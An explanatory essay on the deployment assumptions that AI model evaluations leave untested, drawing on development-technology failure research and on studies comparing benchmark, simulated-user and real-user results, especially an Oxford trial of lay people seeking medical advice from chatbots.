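# Hidden deployment assumptions in AI model evaluations, and the settings where they fail

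## What do model evaluations take for granted about where a model is used?

An evaluation of an AI model is a procedure for judging how well or how safely the model does something. Developers, buyers and regulators use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether one is ready for a job. Usually, a program feeds text to the model and a scoring rule grades the output. People then use the model elsewhere, such as on a phone in a market or at a nurse's desk, and whether the score still applies there depends on conditions that the test never varied.

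Those surroundings are the *deployment setting*: the people, devices, network, workplace and services around a model in real use. A *deployment assumption* is something about the setting that must be true for a test result to carry over to it. Such assumptions fail most often in low-resource settings, meaning places short of staff, money, equipment, connectivity or services. (A low-resource *language* is a different thing, a language with little text for models to learn from. A clinic can be short of everything and still work in English.)

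### Four ways to test a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many medical benchmarks come from professional exams. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) lists MedQA, which draws on the United States medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams. It also lists HealthBench, which scores models in longer conversations using criteria written by physicians. Nobody can test a model on every input in every place, so a benchmark serves as a proxy for performance in use. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a benchmark can do this only if it captures enough of the structure of the deployment setting.

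Most safety tests are also benchmarks, with prompts that invite bad behaviour. They measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, or how much its answers rely on stereotypes. They do not measure how much a refusal harms a person who has nobody else to ask.

In a simulated-user test, a second language model plays the human. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines one such test, τ-bench, in which a simulated customer chats with an AI agent that can change orders in a shop's database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the agent has given the customer the information they needed. The method is cheap, but the result depends on which model plays the customer. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate was 67.0% with one model playing the customer and 75.9% with another.

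A field trial gives the tool to its intended users in the place where they would use it, and compares the results with what happens without the tool. Of the four, only a field trial lets researchers observe the setting directly. It is slow and expensive, and it covers only the setting where it took place.

### Validity, external validity and proxy outcomes

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score. BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, shows how validity can fail. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may pick John out of prejudice, or because it reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across dozens of benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ tracked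 scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. A high score is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Repeating the test would not help, because a reliable measurement, meaning one that gives consistent results, can still have a systematic error (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*).

External validity is whether a result found in one setting holds in another. In a 2024 comparison, models that do well on medical licensing exams lost up to 15% of their performance on cases from a real hospital dataset. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) discuss this comparison in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*.

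A proxy outcome is a convenient measure that stands in for the result that matters. Raman and colleagues give the example of a trial with health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers had a higher opinion of notes written with a model's help, but the help did not improve their choice of which patients to test. In this trial, the workers' opinion of the notes was a misleading proxy for the quality of their testing decisions.

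### One exam question and what it rests on

*MedFuzz* (2024), a study that plants misleading details in medical exam questions to see whether models change their answers, includes a typical item. A 59-year-old woman complains of aches all over her body. She has a history of high blood pressure and recurrent kidney stones, and takes lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide. The candidate must choose what an X-ray of her right hip would most likely show. (The researchers added a family history of sickle cell disease as the trap; without it this is routine exam material.)

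A model's choice of the right option is useful to a real woman with aches only if many other conditions hold. These conditions fall into five groups.

The first assumption is about *users*. Someone with clinical training wrote the exam question and knew to include the kidney stones. A patient writing her own question may leave them out or mention irrelevant details instead. The exam also ends when the candidate marks an option, but in actual use someone has to believe the answer and act on it.

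The item also assumes *literacy and fluency in English*. It is written in complete English sentences, spells drug names correctly, and uses the word "radiograph". A patient might say "picture of my hip" instead, and one who does not write might say it aloud in another language.

The third family of assumptions concerns *connectivity*. In a test, the question and the reply both arrive whole, and nobody pays for the data. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on speakers of underrepresented languages, argues that testing educational tools only under good connections amounts to approving products that many of the intended users cannot reach.

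Evaluations also make assumptions about *devices*. They don't involve a user's phone, so a cracked screen, a full memory or a brother who reads the messages cannot affect the score. Addressing one kind of assumption can also expose another. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which describes an offline assistant for maternal health, notes that working without the network improves availability on phones that can run the assistant but leaves weaker phones unable to run the complete system.

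The last family, *institutional backstops*, is the easiest to miss because the question is full of them. An institutional backstop is a service or body that catches or repairs errors, such as a clinic, laboratory, supervisor, emergency line, regulator or court. The woman already has two diagnoses, so a clinic has seen her before. She also has a supply of two drugs, and there is an X-ray machine and somebody to read the film and notice if the model was wrong. Other MedQA items, reproduced in *ECMR* (2026), a paper on AI reasoning, begin with a man who "presents to the office" or a woman whose brother brings her to the emergency department, so the patient has already reached a doctor. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), on AI in public services, observes that common evaluation tools examine the system and how its developers built it, but typically miss backstops such as a concrete chain of approval.

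Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by testing on questions from the people who will use the system, but *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) notes that such data are hard to collect until the system is in use.

### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Raman and colleagues sort assumptions by the data needed to check them, rather than by where they sit, as the five families do. A *task assumption* concerns the inputs and the conversation, and can be checked with conversation data alone. An *outcome assumption* concerns what people do with the output and what happens as a result, so checking it requires data on behaviour or results.

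They put this formally. Let P_B be the distribution of prompts and responses in the benchmark, and P_D the distribution in deployment. A task assumption is one that a statistical test of the hypothesis P_B = P_D can address. An outcome assumption involves something outside both distributions, such as whether the woman went for the X-ray, and no improvement to the benchmark will bring it in. The gap between performance in deployment, R_D, and performance on the benchmark, R_B, is then roughly a sum of contributions, one for each assumption *a*:

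R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

An assumption that holds contributes about zero to the sum. The sum is approximate because the size of each Γ depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. Raman and colleagues offer it as a way to rank assumptions rather than to measure them. They applied it to an Oxford trial of lay users and attributed about half the lost accuracy to each type.

A single family can contain both task and outcome assumptions. In the users family, how a question is worded is a task matter, and whether the person follows the advice is an outcome matter. Assumptions about backstops are nearly all outcome assumptions. Connectivity and devices don't fit either category well, because a person whose phone could not load the service leaves no conversation to compare, and a log of successful chats makes the service look better than it is. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction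 between task and outcome is a spectrum and that some assumptions need both kinds of data.

### What researchers found when they looked at evaluation practice

The most direct evidence on how machine-learning researchers evaluate models is *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). It sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. In 175 of those, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, roughly like testing pupils on their textbook exercises with the numbers changed. Only 53 used any other kind of test data. Thirty-one reported statistical significance, 26 gave error bars or some other measure of variation, and none analysed fairness between groups.

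Hutchinson and colleagues do not attribute this to carelessness. They point out that the right evaluation depends on its purpose, just as a good glass for a toddler differs from a good glass for serving wine to one's boss. Much research evaluates the learning algorithm, and familiar test data are a sensible choice for that purpose. The problem arises when someone uses the resulting score to judge how the model will behave among particular people and institutions.

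To get from that question to a plain accuracy figure, they argue, one has to accept six simplifications in turn:

1. Only consequences matter, and not how developers obtained the data or what duties they owe.
2. The surroundings reduce to an input and a correct answer.
3. Once the model has made its prediction, the input no longer matters, so there is no need to see which people the errors fell on.
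4. A single number can express the effect on each person, and one can average those numbers.
5. All errors are equally bad.
6. Accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use.

The final quantity is P(ŷ′ = y′), the probability that the model's answer on a test item matches the answer key. For the woman with the aching hip, most of what matters is lost at the second step, which removes the phone, the network, the person who acts on the advice and the clinic that might correct it. A more varied set of questions fixes the sixth step but not the second.

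### Whether practice has changed

Evaluation practice has changed somewhat, mostly in what researchers write about their benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, about the same share as the 31 of 195 papers that reported significance in the older sample. The two reviews overlap in time and cover different kinds of paper, so comparing them doesn't directly measure change, but they give no sign of a major shift.

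Medical benchmarks look no stronger. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) graded 56 of them against a checklist, using a language model for initial scores that three researchers then corrected. They judged 37 insufficiently diverse or representative and found only 21 grounded in highly realistic scenarios. Fifty did not test robustness, which is whether answers hold up under small changes to the input, such as a patient's misspellings.

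The newest evidence on safety tests comes from a study by Desai and colleagues, which found that benchmarks sharing a safety label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge predicted their agreement better than whether they aimed to measure the same thing. Weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since "safety" may cover several things, but a buyer cannot substitute one safety score for another. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. The study itself used only benchmarks in English or Latin characters, to avoid restricting which models it could include, and only single-turn tasks, to limit computing.

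In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited 16 benchmarks of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend) and found none that scores whether the output helps a user check it. This omission matters little when the user can easily ask a specialist, but for someone working alone, checking the answer themselves may be the only safeguard left.

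### Harmless in one place, decisive in another

Evaluators can overlook a deployment assumption when they work in a setting where it holds. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 5 of every 100 consultations. Where pharmacists, laboratories and follow-up visits catch 90% of these errors, 1 patient in 200 is left with an uncorrected mistake. Where they catch only 10%, the figure is 9 in 200. The model and its benchmark score are the same in both settings, but an evaluator in the first could fail to notice how much patients depend on those checks.

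A failed assumption does not always make things worse, though. Where the alternative to the model is no advice at all, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a teaching hospital might still leave patients better off. Scores themselves can miss in either direction. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced the simulated customers with people in the United States, success on tasks that the simulation had completed 60% of the time fell to 39.0%. On tasks where the simulation had failed in all five attempts, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. (Some of that second gap is probably chance, since five failures in a row can be bad luck.)

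These settings also exist in rich countries, where some people share a phone, read with difficulty or live hours from a hospital. In the same study, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people over 55 the gap was 19 points, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, compared with 49.2% for SAE speakers and 41.0% for AAVE speakers.

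The study compared ways of speaking, but its participants' literacy, connection and devices were close to what the benchmark assumes. Every participant described their own English as proficient or better, was online, and had a device good enough for a chat of half an hour or more. The results therefore don't show that the country hardly matters.

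## What did earlier technology projects in poor countries learn about such mismatches?

Long before language models existed, governments and aid agencies installed computers in places unlike the offices where engineers had designed them. The field that studies such projects is called information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D). Its researchers have worked on subjects including shared phones and interfaces for people who cannot read, and much of their published work is about failure.

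Heeks, in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), estimated from survey data that 35% of online-government projects in developing countries were total failures, meaning they were abandoned or never finished. Another 50% were partial failures, and 15% succeeded. Masiero, in *The Origins of Failure* (2016), repeats these figures but warns that they reflect the period when they were produced and that newer ones were lacking. Projects fail in rich countries too. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* counts Britain's £12.4 billion health-service IT programme as a partial failure, but says people might call it a success ten years later.

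### The design–reality gap

Heeks's explanation is that designers build assumptions about a place into every system, and that the risk of failure grows with the distance between those assumptions and the actual place. This distance is the *design–reality gap*. It has seven dimensions:

- information: the data people need, and the data they have
- technology: equipment, software, power and connection
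- processes: how the work gets done
- objectives and values: what the people involved want, including their politics
- staffing and skills
- management systems and structures: who owns the system and who reports to whom
- other resources, mainly time and money

An assessor scores each dimension from 0, for no gap, to 10, for a gap large enough to make the project fail, so the total runs from 0 to 70. A project scoring 14 or below may well succeed. One scoring 15 to 28 might partly fail, and one scoring 29 to 42 will probably partly fail and could fail totally. A project scoring 43 to 56 may well fail, and one scoring 57 or more almost certainly will, unless somebody closes the gaps. The five bands are nearly equal in width, which suggests that Heeks set them by judgement and did not fit them to the results of past projects.

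According to Masiero, Heeks found that large gaps tend to arise when designers plan for a rational organisation but meet one that runs on politics and habit, when they move a private-sector system into a government office, or when they move a rich country's system into a poor one. *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail*, by Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, applied the same model to health care, so a clinic is a reasonable place to try it.

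### Scoring an AI tool for a rural clinic

Suppose a company designs an AI advice tool for a town clinic with doctors, electronic records and broadband. A health ministry then gives the tool to a rural clinic with one nurse.

| Dimension | What the design assumes | What the rural clinic has | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Electronic records with test results | A paper register and the patient's memory | 6 |
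| Technology | Desktop computers, broadband, steady power | One phone, weak signal, power cuts | 7 |
| Processes | The nurse asks the tool, then a doctor signs off | The nurse decides alone | 5 |
| Objectives and values | Catching rare diagnoses | Getting through the queue | 3 |
| Staffing and skills | Two doctors and four nurses | One nurse | 8 |
| Management systems and structures | A help desk and a way to report errors | A supervisor who visits every few months | 6 |
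| Other resources | Ten minutes per patient, a software budget | Three minutes, no budget | 8 |
| **Total** | | | **43** |

A total of 43 puts the tool just inside the band for projects that may well fail. In the town clinic, every row would be close to 0. The model's accuracy is not part of the score.

The ministry can narrow the gap by changing either the tool or the clinic. A version that runs offline might lower the technology score from 7 to 3, and a doctor on call by telephone might reduce the staffing score from 8 to 5. Together, these changes would bring the total down to 36, which is still high enough to be a concern.

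The example also shows problems with the total, which is less useful than the individual rows. One point less on any row would have moved the tool into a milder band, and two assessors could easily differ by a point. The missing doctor raises both the processes score and the staffing score, so the total partly counts the same problem twice. Worse, adding the scores can hide a fatal gap. A clinic with no electricity might score 10 for technology and 0 for everything else. Its total of 10 would place the project in the "may well succeed" band, although nobody could switch the tool on.

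### Does the score predict failure?

*Minding the Design Reality Gap* (Ayoung and Abbott, 2021) applied the method to eight telecentres in Ghana. These public rooms with computers and an internet connection were opened by the government between 2005 and 2009 in one of the country's poorest regions. Ayoung and Abbott took the intended design from the official blueprint and asked 30 users, 11 managers and 8 local officials to score the gaps. The average total, including the researchers' own scores, was 44.8, in the "may well fail" band.

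But by then, five of the eight centres had already closed. People who know that a centre has shut will probably remember its gaps as large, so the scores reflect past failure more than they predict it. The scores also don't seem to separate good centres from bad. Each official's total lies between 45 and 49, and each manager's between 42 and 47, even though some centres were still running. Ayoung and Abbott did not publish the scores for each centre, which a proper comparison would need.

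They also acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, that it identifies obstacles but not the forces that might overcome them, and that it assumes a single design. The users in Ghana, however, had their own idea of what a telecentre should be.

Masiero objects that the model describes the type of gap but not why designers left it there. She studied the computerisation of ration cards in Kerala, in south India, where poor households buy subsidised rice and other basics from ration shops. Her 126 interviews showed that plenty of people used the system, but it still missed its objectives because its design did not match the programme's core purpose. She calls this *expectation failure*. An AI service could fail in the same way, so a high number of chats does not prove that it works.

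Most gap studies look back at finished projects, but Lessa, Negash and Belachew, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, assessed an Ethiopian city's land-records system while it was still being introduced. Records could be retrieved more quickly, but officials sometimes bypassed the system for personal gain. The study was meant to recommend improvements, so it didn't test prediction either.

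USC CESR's *Case Study* reports that the World Bank compared ratings of the design quality of 385 projects with their results at closing. Of the projects with satisfactory designs, 74% also had satisfactory outcomes, and those with weaker designs were twice as likely to fail. These figures suggest that judging a design early can be informative. But the Bank used a different set of ratings from Heeks's seven dimensions, so its figures don't show whether those dimensions are the right way to judge a design.

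### Technology as an amplifier

Heeks compares a system with a place, while Kentaro Toyama starts from the people and institutions already there. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argues that technology multiplies what they can and want to do, but cannot substitute for ability or intent they lack.

Let *c* be what an institution achieves without the technology. On the usual view, a tool adds a fixed benefit *b*, so the result is *c* + *b*, and weak and strong institutions gain equally. On Toyama's view, which he does not put in symbols, the tool multiplies *c* by *m*, so the gain is (*m* − 1)*c*. If *m* = 1.2, a clinic that treats 80 patients a week correctly would treat 16 more correctly, and one that treats 20 correctly would treat 4 more. Where officials are corrupt, *c* may be negative, and the tool then makes matters worse.

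Toyama gives three reasons why better-off people gain more from technology. They have better access to it, more skill and better connections to draw on when using it, and often more motivation to use it for self-improvement. To isolate the second reason, he imagines giving a researcher and a poor farmer the same internet-connected computer and a day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, and the difference could not be due to the computer.

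Toyama's historical cases include television, which the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm hoped in 1964 would transform teaching and farming in poor countries. Half of Indian households eventually had a set, but people mostly watched entertainment, and illiteracy and poverty persisted. Toyama also draws on Mark Warschauer's finding that computers helped well-run schools but did nothing for struggling ones, or harmed them.

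If Toyama is right, a trial in a good hospital will overstate what a tool can do in a weak one, even if the tool works perfectly in both. The rival view is that a tool helps most where skill is scarcest, because it supplies the missing skill. In principle, comparing how much a tool helps in strong and weak clinics could show which view is right.

The political scientist Archon Fung, replying to Toyama in Boston Review, questioned whether capacity exists apart from a particular technology. His three-year-old could find and play a favourite game on an iPhone, so more people count as capable when a tool demands less of them. Fung also argued that a few great successes can make up for many failures, and that engineers can design for the disadvantaged. One of his examples was Ushahidi, a platform first used to map election violence in Kenya.

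Mobile phones are the harder case for the theory, since their effects are hard to reconcile with the idea that the disadvantaged gain least. *Technology and Development in low-income settings*, an unsigned review and so a weak source, reports that phones nearly eliminated price differences between fish markets in Kerala. In Niger, mobile coverage reportedly narrowed differences in grain prices by 10–16%, with the strongest effects in remote places. The same review describes a clinic-inspection app that fits the theory well, because inspections rose sharply at first but staff attendance did not improve.

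Toyama explains the success of phones by saying that nearly everyone wants to talk and knows how, so phones had plenty to amplify. This is plausible, but it shows how hard the theory is to refute, because no result can count against it if we infer capacity from a project's success. A fair test would measure capacity before the project starts. Warschauer's comparison of schools comes closest to this, but most of the telecentre evidence is case studies that Toyama himself calls limited in rigour and scale.

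### Why pilots worked and national programmes did not

Telecentres had some early successes. A farmer in south India saved an okra crop worth over $100 to him after a video call with a university expert. Enthusiasts called for a centre in each of India's 640,000 villages. But a rural centre cost more than $100 a month to run, so a centre in every village would have cost at least $768 million a year. Most centres couldn't cover their costs, and many closed within months or a few years.

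The minority of centres that did well usually had a committed non-profit behind them or an unusually able owner. Toyama concludes that the best predictor of success was a capable person who cared about the centre and would find money, training and repairs for it. A pilot tends to have such a person, but a national programme that buys thousands of computers can't also supply thousands of such people. Toyama uses the phrase "myth of scale" for the belief that spreading the technology will spread the benefit.

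The Ghanaian centres struggled once their initial support ran out. A national agency supplied the equipment and handed the centres to district governments with little money. Most centres still had their original computers more than a decade later. One manager waited two or three days for the district to buy electricity credit. A district official admitted that the manager's pay was always late, sometimes by eight or nine months. Some managers used skills they had learned at the centre to get better jobs, and left. Another manager said customers stopped coming when the connection failed. The manager of the only fully working centre was on the district's payroll. Ayoung and Abbott conclude that the centres were fit for their purpose and failed mainly for lack of commitment and money.

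The same thing can happen in a trial of an AI tool. If the research team buys the data, replaces broken phones, retrains new nurses and calls anyone who stops using the tool, the trial measures the tool and the team together. The result is still valid, but only for places that will have a similar team. Researchers can show this by reporting the hours and money spent on support. Toyama similarly urges them to report everything a success depended on, not just "the final technology cherry on top".

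### How these ideas entered AI evaluation

Sambasivan, who led research on human–computer interaction at Google Research India, has criticised developers for treating model performance as the sign of success. She warns that the resulting tools can displace arrangements that already worked in low-resource settings. A gap score would not measure that loss because it compares the new system with its surroundings, not with what it replaces.

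The fullest attempt to evaluate an AI tool with ideas from development theory comes from India, where the non-profit Noora Health lets patients and their families send questions by WhatsApp after they leave hospital. About a million people had subscribed, and sixteen nurses answered questions in six languages, passing the difficult ones to doctors. In *Nurturing Capabilities*, Khullar, Nalin and colleagues (2025) describe developing and deploying a language-model tool over nine months to reduce the nurses' workload.

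They assessed whether the nurses' workload fell and whether the tool helped them answer more questions and learn new skills. These measures did not fully capture what the nurses hoped to achieve with it. To analyse the difference, Khullar and colleagues used the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, which evaluates well-being by people's real freedom to do what they have reason to value. On this view, a lighter workload is a proxy outcome that workers may welcome even if it isn't what they most wanted.

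The tool also created work. Because a wrong answer about health could hurt someone, the team added people to check the model's output, and the nurses could not do this themselves. An evaluation of the nurses' work alone would have counted the labour the tool saved but not the labour of checking. Another organisation that copied the tool without the checkers could not expect the same safety, because they are there to catch its errors. The study covers a single service, and three of its five authors worked for the organisations running it, but this point about hidden labour doesn't depend on the nurses' opinions.

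*Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people in emerging markets who are using digital technology for the first time. It argues that the leading benchmarks implicitly assume mature infrastructure and well-resourced organisations. The index rates an AI system as weak, moderate or strong on ten dimensions, grouped under efficiency, practicality and social integrity. Unlike Heeks's method, it does not rate the system for a particular place, so a tool could earn a strong rating for low running costs and still be too expensive for a clinic with no budget.

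Rawat and colleagues present the index as a check on the preconditions for usefulness, and say that only evaluation with local people can show whether a tool is useful. So far they have tried it in eleven interviews with founders, developers and others who build AI products for these markets. The interviewees found it helpful for thinking about trade-offs but wanted evidence from specific fields and the views of more kinds of people. Nobody has yet used it to rate tools before launch and then checked which ones first-time users kept using.

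## How much accuracy is lost when ordinary people do the asking?

Medical advice is a convenient area for measuring how untrained users affect a model's accuracy, because researchers can give the same case to a model alone and to a person who may consult it. A team led from the University of Oxford did this in 2024 and reported the results in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Language models working alone named a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in about a third of cases, which was less often than people without the models.

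### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a patient at home has to decide whether to seek care, and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the illnesses they would consider in each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

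The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, an online panel, and assigned them at random to four groups, each balanced to resemble the national population. Three groups each chatted with a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group.

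Participants answered two questions about each scenario. The first asked which of five levels of care the patient needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance. The second asked which illnesses they had considered, and the answer counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The team also tested the models alone by giving each one the full text of every scenario with the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

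| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant illness | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

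The control group's odds of naming a relevant illness were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers on level of care were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

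People using the models scored about 60 points lower than the models alone at naming illnesses, and did worse than people using a search engine. The gap was only about 12 points for choosing the level of care, which decides whether a patient goes to hospital, partly because the models weren't very good at this themselves. On this task, Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people who used it.

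The comparison also depends on the control group's access to the NHS website, which is free, reliable and written for lay readers in their own language. A model that adds nothing to that website might still help someone who has no equivalent, but the trial can't show whether it would.

Participants who had used GPT-4o were nonetheless more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes. An evaluation with user enthusiasm as a proxy would have led to the wrong conclusion.

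### Where the information went missing

Participants did not always give the model the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and in only 7 of those 16 did the participant mention more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which point towards gallstones.

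Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light, but only one added that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person that it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and advised going to the emergency room. It suggested to the other that it was a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. The missing detail may explain the different advice. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean commented in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). But models can also answer the same message differently from one attempt to the next, and one reply to each person isn't enough to tell whether the wording or chance made the difference.

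The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the person gave more detail. In two others, it expanded on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply mixed up emergency numbers from different countries.

More went missing between the model's reply and the person's answer. The models suggested 2.21 possible illnesses per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 illnesses on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone picking blindly from the model's suggestions would have done almost as well. (GPT-4o extracted these lists from the conversations, so the counts will contain some errors.)

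Participants' habits varied widely. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to raise anything else. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later. Some participants corrected the model when it went wrong. For example, when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), the participant steered it back to the right answer.

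### Exam questions and simulated patients as warnings

A trial with 1,298 people is expensive, so a cheaper way to predict its result would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two possible methods.

For the first, they took 236 questions about the illnesses in their scenarios from MedQA, an exam benchmark, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used that model. The exam score was higher in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming illnesses, and in 26 of the 30 for choosing the level of care. More seriously, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where its users scored under 20%. Some of the exam scores are imprecise, since only 6 questions matched the tinnitus scenario and 10 matched the brain haemorrhage scenario. Still, the scores would have given a buyer little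 help in finding the risky topics.

For the second, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario, the same two questions, and an instruction to act like someone with no medical knowledge, then chatted with one of the three models. Over 300 such conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant illness 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results. Their answers also varied far less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

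The tests with simulated patients mostly failed to show which scenarios were harder for real people, which they could have done if they had overstated accuracy by the same amount in every scenario. For the level of care, the slope of the line relating human scores to simulated scores was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that where simulated patients scored 30 points higher, real people scored about 10 points higher. For naming illnesses, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which is essentially no relationship. But each line rests on only ten scenarios, with margins of error as high as ±0.51, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

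Later research suggests why simulated users are unreliable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, the test with the simulated shop customer. The simulated users gave more information at the start, cooperated more, and objected less often when a conversation went badly. Many of them also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

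*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) found the same pattern in a different task, in which people or models described a visual layout for another model to reproduce. Most models described the whole layout in their first message, while people did it bit by bit, and pairs that included a person produced layouts further from the target. It was also hard to get the models to give instructions the way people do. In the Oxford study, the real and simulated patients started from the same text, so if the simulated patients passed on more of it at once, that alone would produce some of the difference.

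Seshadri and colleagues also found that the success rate varied less between runs when GPT-4o played both the shop's agent and its customer than when a different model, Sonnet 3.7, played the customer. They suggest that similar models may produce more stable results together. An evaluator could easily mistake this stability for accuracy, but in the study's comparison the simulated success rates differed from those of people in the United States by about 15 points on average.

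Simulated users can also affect a model before anyone tests it, because developers now train assistants by having them talk to other models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that most of this training relies on role-playing models, which tend to be predictable, cooperative and well organised. An assistant trained only with such users gets little practice with people who forget to mention important details, such as where it hurts.

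Simulation is still useful because it is quick and repeatable, and it can expose faults that would appear with any user. A good result shows that the assistant can handle that simulator.

### A setting where almost everything else held

The gap appeared even though the Oxford trial's setting was easy in most respects, and assumptions about literacy, devices and connectivity largely held. All the participants spoke English, read each scenario as clear text, typed their questions, and had a device and a connection good enough for an online study. When a technical fault made GPT-4o and Llama 3 time out, the team replaced the 98 participants whose models had failed to respond. That was reasonable given the trial's aim, but it meant that a lost connection could hardly lower anyone's score.

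The trial is therefore good evidence about the *users* family of assumptions, but almost no evidence about the others. No participant went to a clinic, so the trial did not test whether a clinic would have caught the mistake. We also can't simply add further losses to the Oxford figure for a place where people read with difficulty or the network drops, because the control group there would have a harder time too.

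The participants were also acting, and it is hard to say whether this raised or lowered their accuracy. They read a written description of their symptoms, whereas real patients have to find the words themselves. But a real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully than someone earning £2.25 for the session. Bean and colleagues note that their design leaves out the stress of a life-threatening illness. They also chose common illnesses, whose symptoms many people recognise, and say that results might differ for rare ones.

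### Splitting the 61 points

Raman and colleagues used the Oxford data to put numbers into their formula, R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a, for the fall in naming illnesses. The models scored about 95% on the complete scenarios and the people using them about 34%, so the contributions have to add up to −61 points. Raman and colleagues obtained them by dropping one assumption at a time:

1. The model reads the doctors' full scenario and scores 95%.
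2. The model reads a single message written by a participant and scores 83%. The loss of 12 points comes from how people put their question.
3. The participant and the model talk over several turns, and the score falls to 64%. The loss of 19 points comes from the back-and-forth.
4. The participant gives the final answer instead of the model, and the score is 34%. This is a further loss of 30 points.

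Steps 2 and 3 break task assumptions and together account for 31 points of the lost accuracy. Step 4 breaks an outcome assumption, so even a benchmark with realistic conversations would not measure the 30 points lost there.

The drop in step 3 seems odd, since a longer conversation should give the model more information. One possible reason is that people don't always ask for a diagnosis. Someone who wants to know whether to see a doctor may get a sensible answer that names no illness, and that answer would count as a miss. The size of the drop is plausible, because in Bean and colleagues' own count, the model mentioned a relevant illness in an average of about 69% of conversations, which is close to 64%.

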